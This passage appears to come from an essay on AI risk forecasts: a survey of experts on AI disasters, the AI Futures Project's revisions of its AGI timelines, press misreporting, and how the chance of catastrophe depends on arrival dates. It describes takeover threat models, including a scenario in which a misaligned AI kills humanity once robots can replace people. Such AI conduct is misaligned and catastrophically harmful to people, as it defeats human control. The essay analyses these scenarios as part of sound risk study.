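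The scenarios describe how capable AI is in a particular year, so they do not isolate the pace of progress. Progress might be slow up to 2030 because the feedback loop is weak or because a fast loop has not started yet. A catastrophe on this scale would be terrible but not irreversible, so these figures cannot replace estimates of extinction or permanent loss of control.

The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They consider such a disaster far more likely than a catastrophe, even if AI progresses rapidly, and some expected such events to prompt protective laws in time. For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, those laws would have to fail or come too late. The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds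 by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on release because the models had already been released, but it shows that a government can act within days once it decides to.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Few forecasters have published as many revisions as the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces the views of two authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, back to before the project existed. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2032 by the end of 2024.

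The later revisions concern several milestones, so a difference between one row of this table and the next does not always reflect a change of mind.

| When they forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | The same | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| August 2026 | AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | November 2027 | January 2030 |
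| November 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human researchers | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2027 |

Newspapers reported the January revision as a delay to the end of humanity, as in the Irish Examiner's headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The project objected that reporters had compared its earlier most likely year with its new median, and that it had never been confident of 2027. Headline writers also presented a date for an AI ability as a date for human extinction. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that the revised forecast no longer included an estimate of when humanity might be destroyed.

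Even in the original scenario, the point of no return comes years before the deaths. Lifland puts it in late 2027, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but the AI waits until 2030 to kill everyone, when robots have built enough factories and power plants for it to manage without people. The years before 2030 could seem fine to most people in such a world, and a forecaster who waited for deaths would find out at least two years too late to act.

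Forecast dates began moving earlier again in the spring. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, and he gave a one-in-ten chance that the milestone would come after April 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that it would come after October 2070. Their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for the chance that governments or companies slow it down.

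METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put its effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. METR's estimate is uncertain, but a surprise of that size is a reason to distrust the width of their forecast ranges as well as the old dates.

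In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many of those who revised their forecasts should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He also reports that Christiano, long the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He says Christiano has also called for a pause.

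### Whether the risk moved with the dates

The AI Futures Project has published its forecast dates in far more detail than its estimates of risk. The January history gives both men's median dates over several years but no probability of catastrophe. The summary of the November update calls a pause "incredibly urgent" but doesn't give a probability either. Readers can therefore follow how the dates have changed, but they have to infer any change in the estimated risk.

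Some of the authors' reasons don't depend on dates. In the AXRP interview, which took place before the spring revision, Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50%, and said many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote *AI 2027*. He argued that keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources. This applies equally to an AI built in 2027 or 2035, so a new date gives him no reason to change his estimate. His estimate is also lower than Yudkowsky and Soares would give, even though he expects AI to be able to take over soon.

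Other reasons do depend on time. Lifland said that slower takeoffs felt less pressing because people "can do stuff about them later". The November update warns that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and that if a company trained one in the near future, China could probably steal the method. More years would make both problems easier to solve. On these grounds, the chance that people lose control should have fallen in January, when the forecast dates moved later, and risen in November, when they moved earlier.

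The two-branch formula works for arrival dates as well as for pace. If catastrophe is 60% likely when AI becomes able to replace human researchers in 2027, and 35% likely when that happens later, raising the chance of a 2027 arrival from 20% to 60% raises the total chance of catastrophe from 40% to 50%. If the project published its chance of catastrophe for each possible arrival year, readers could calculate how much its overall estimate depends on the date.
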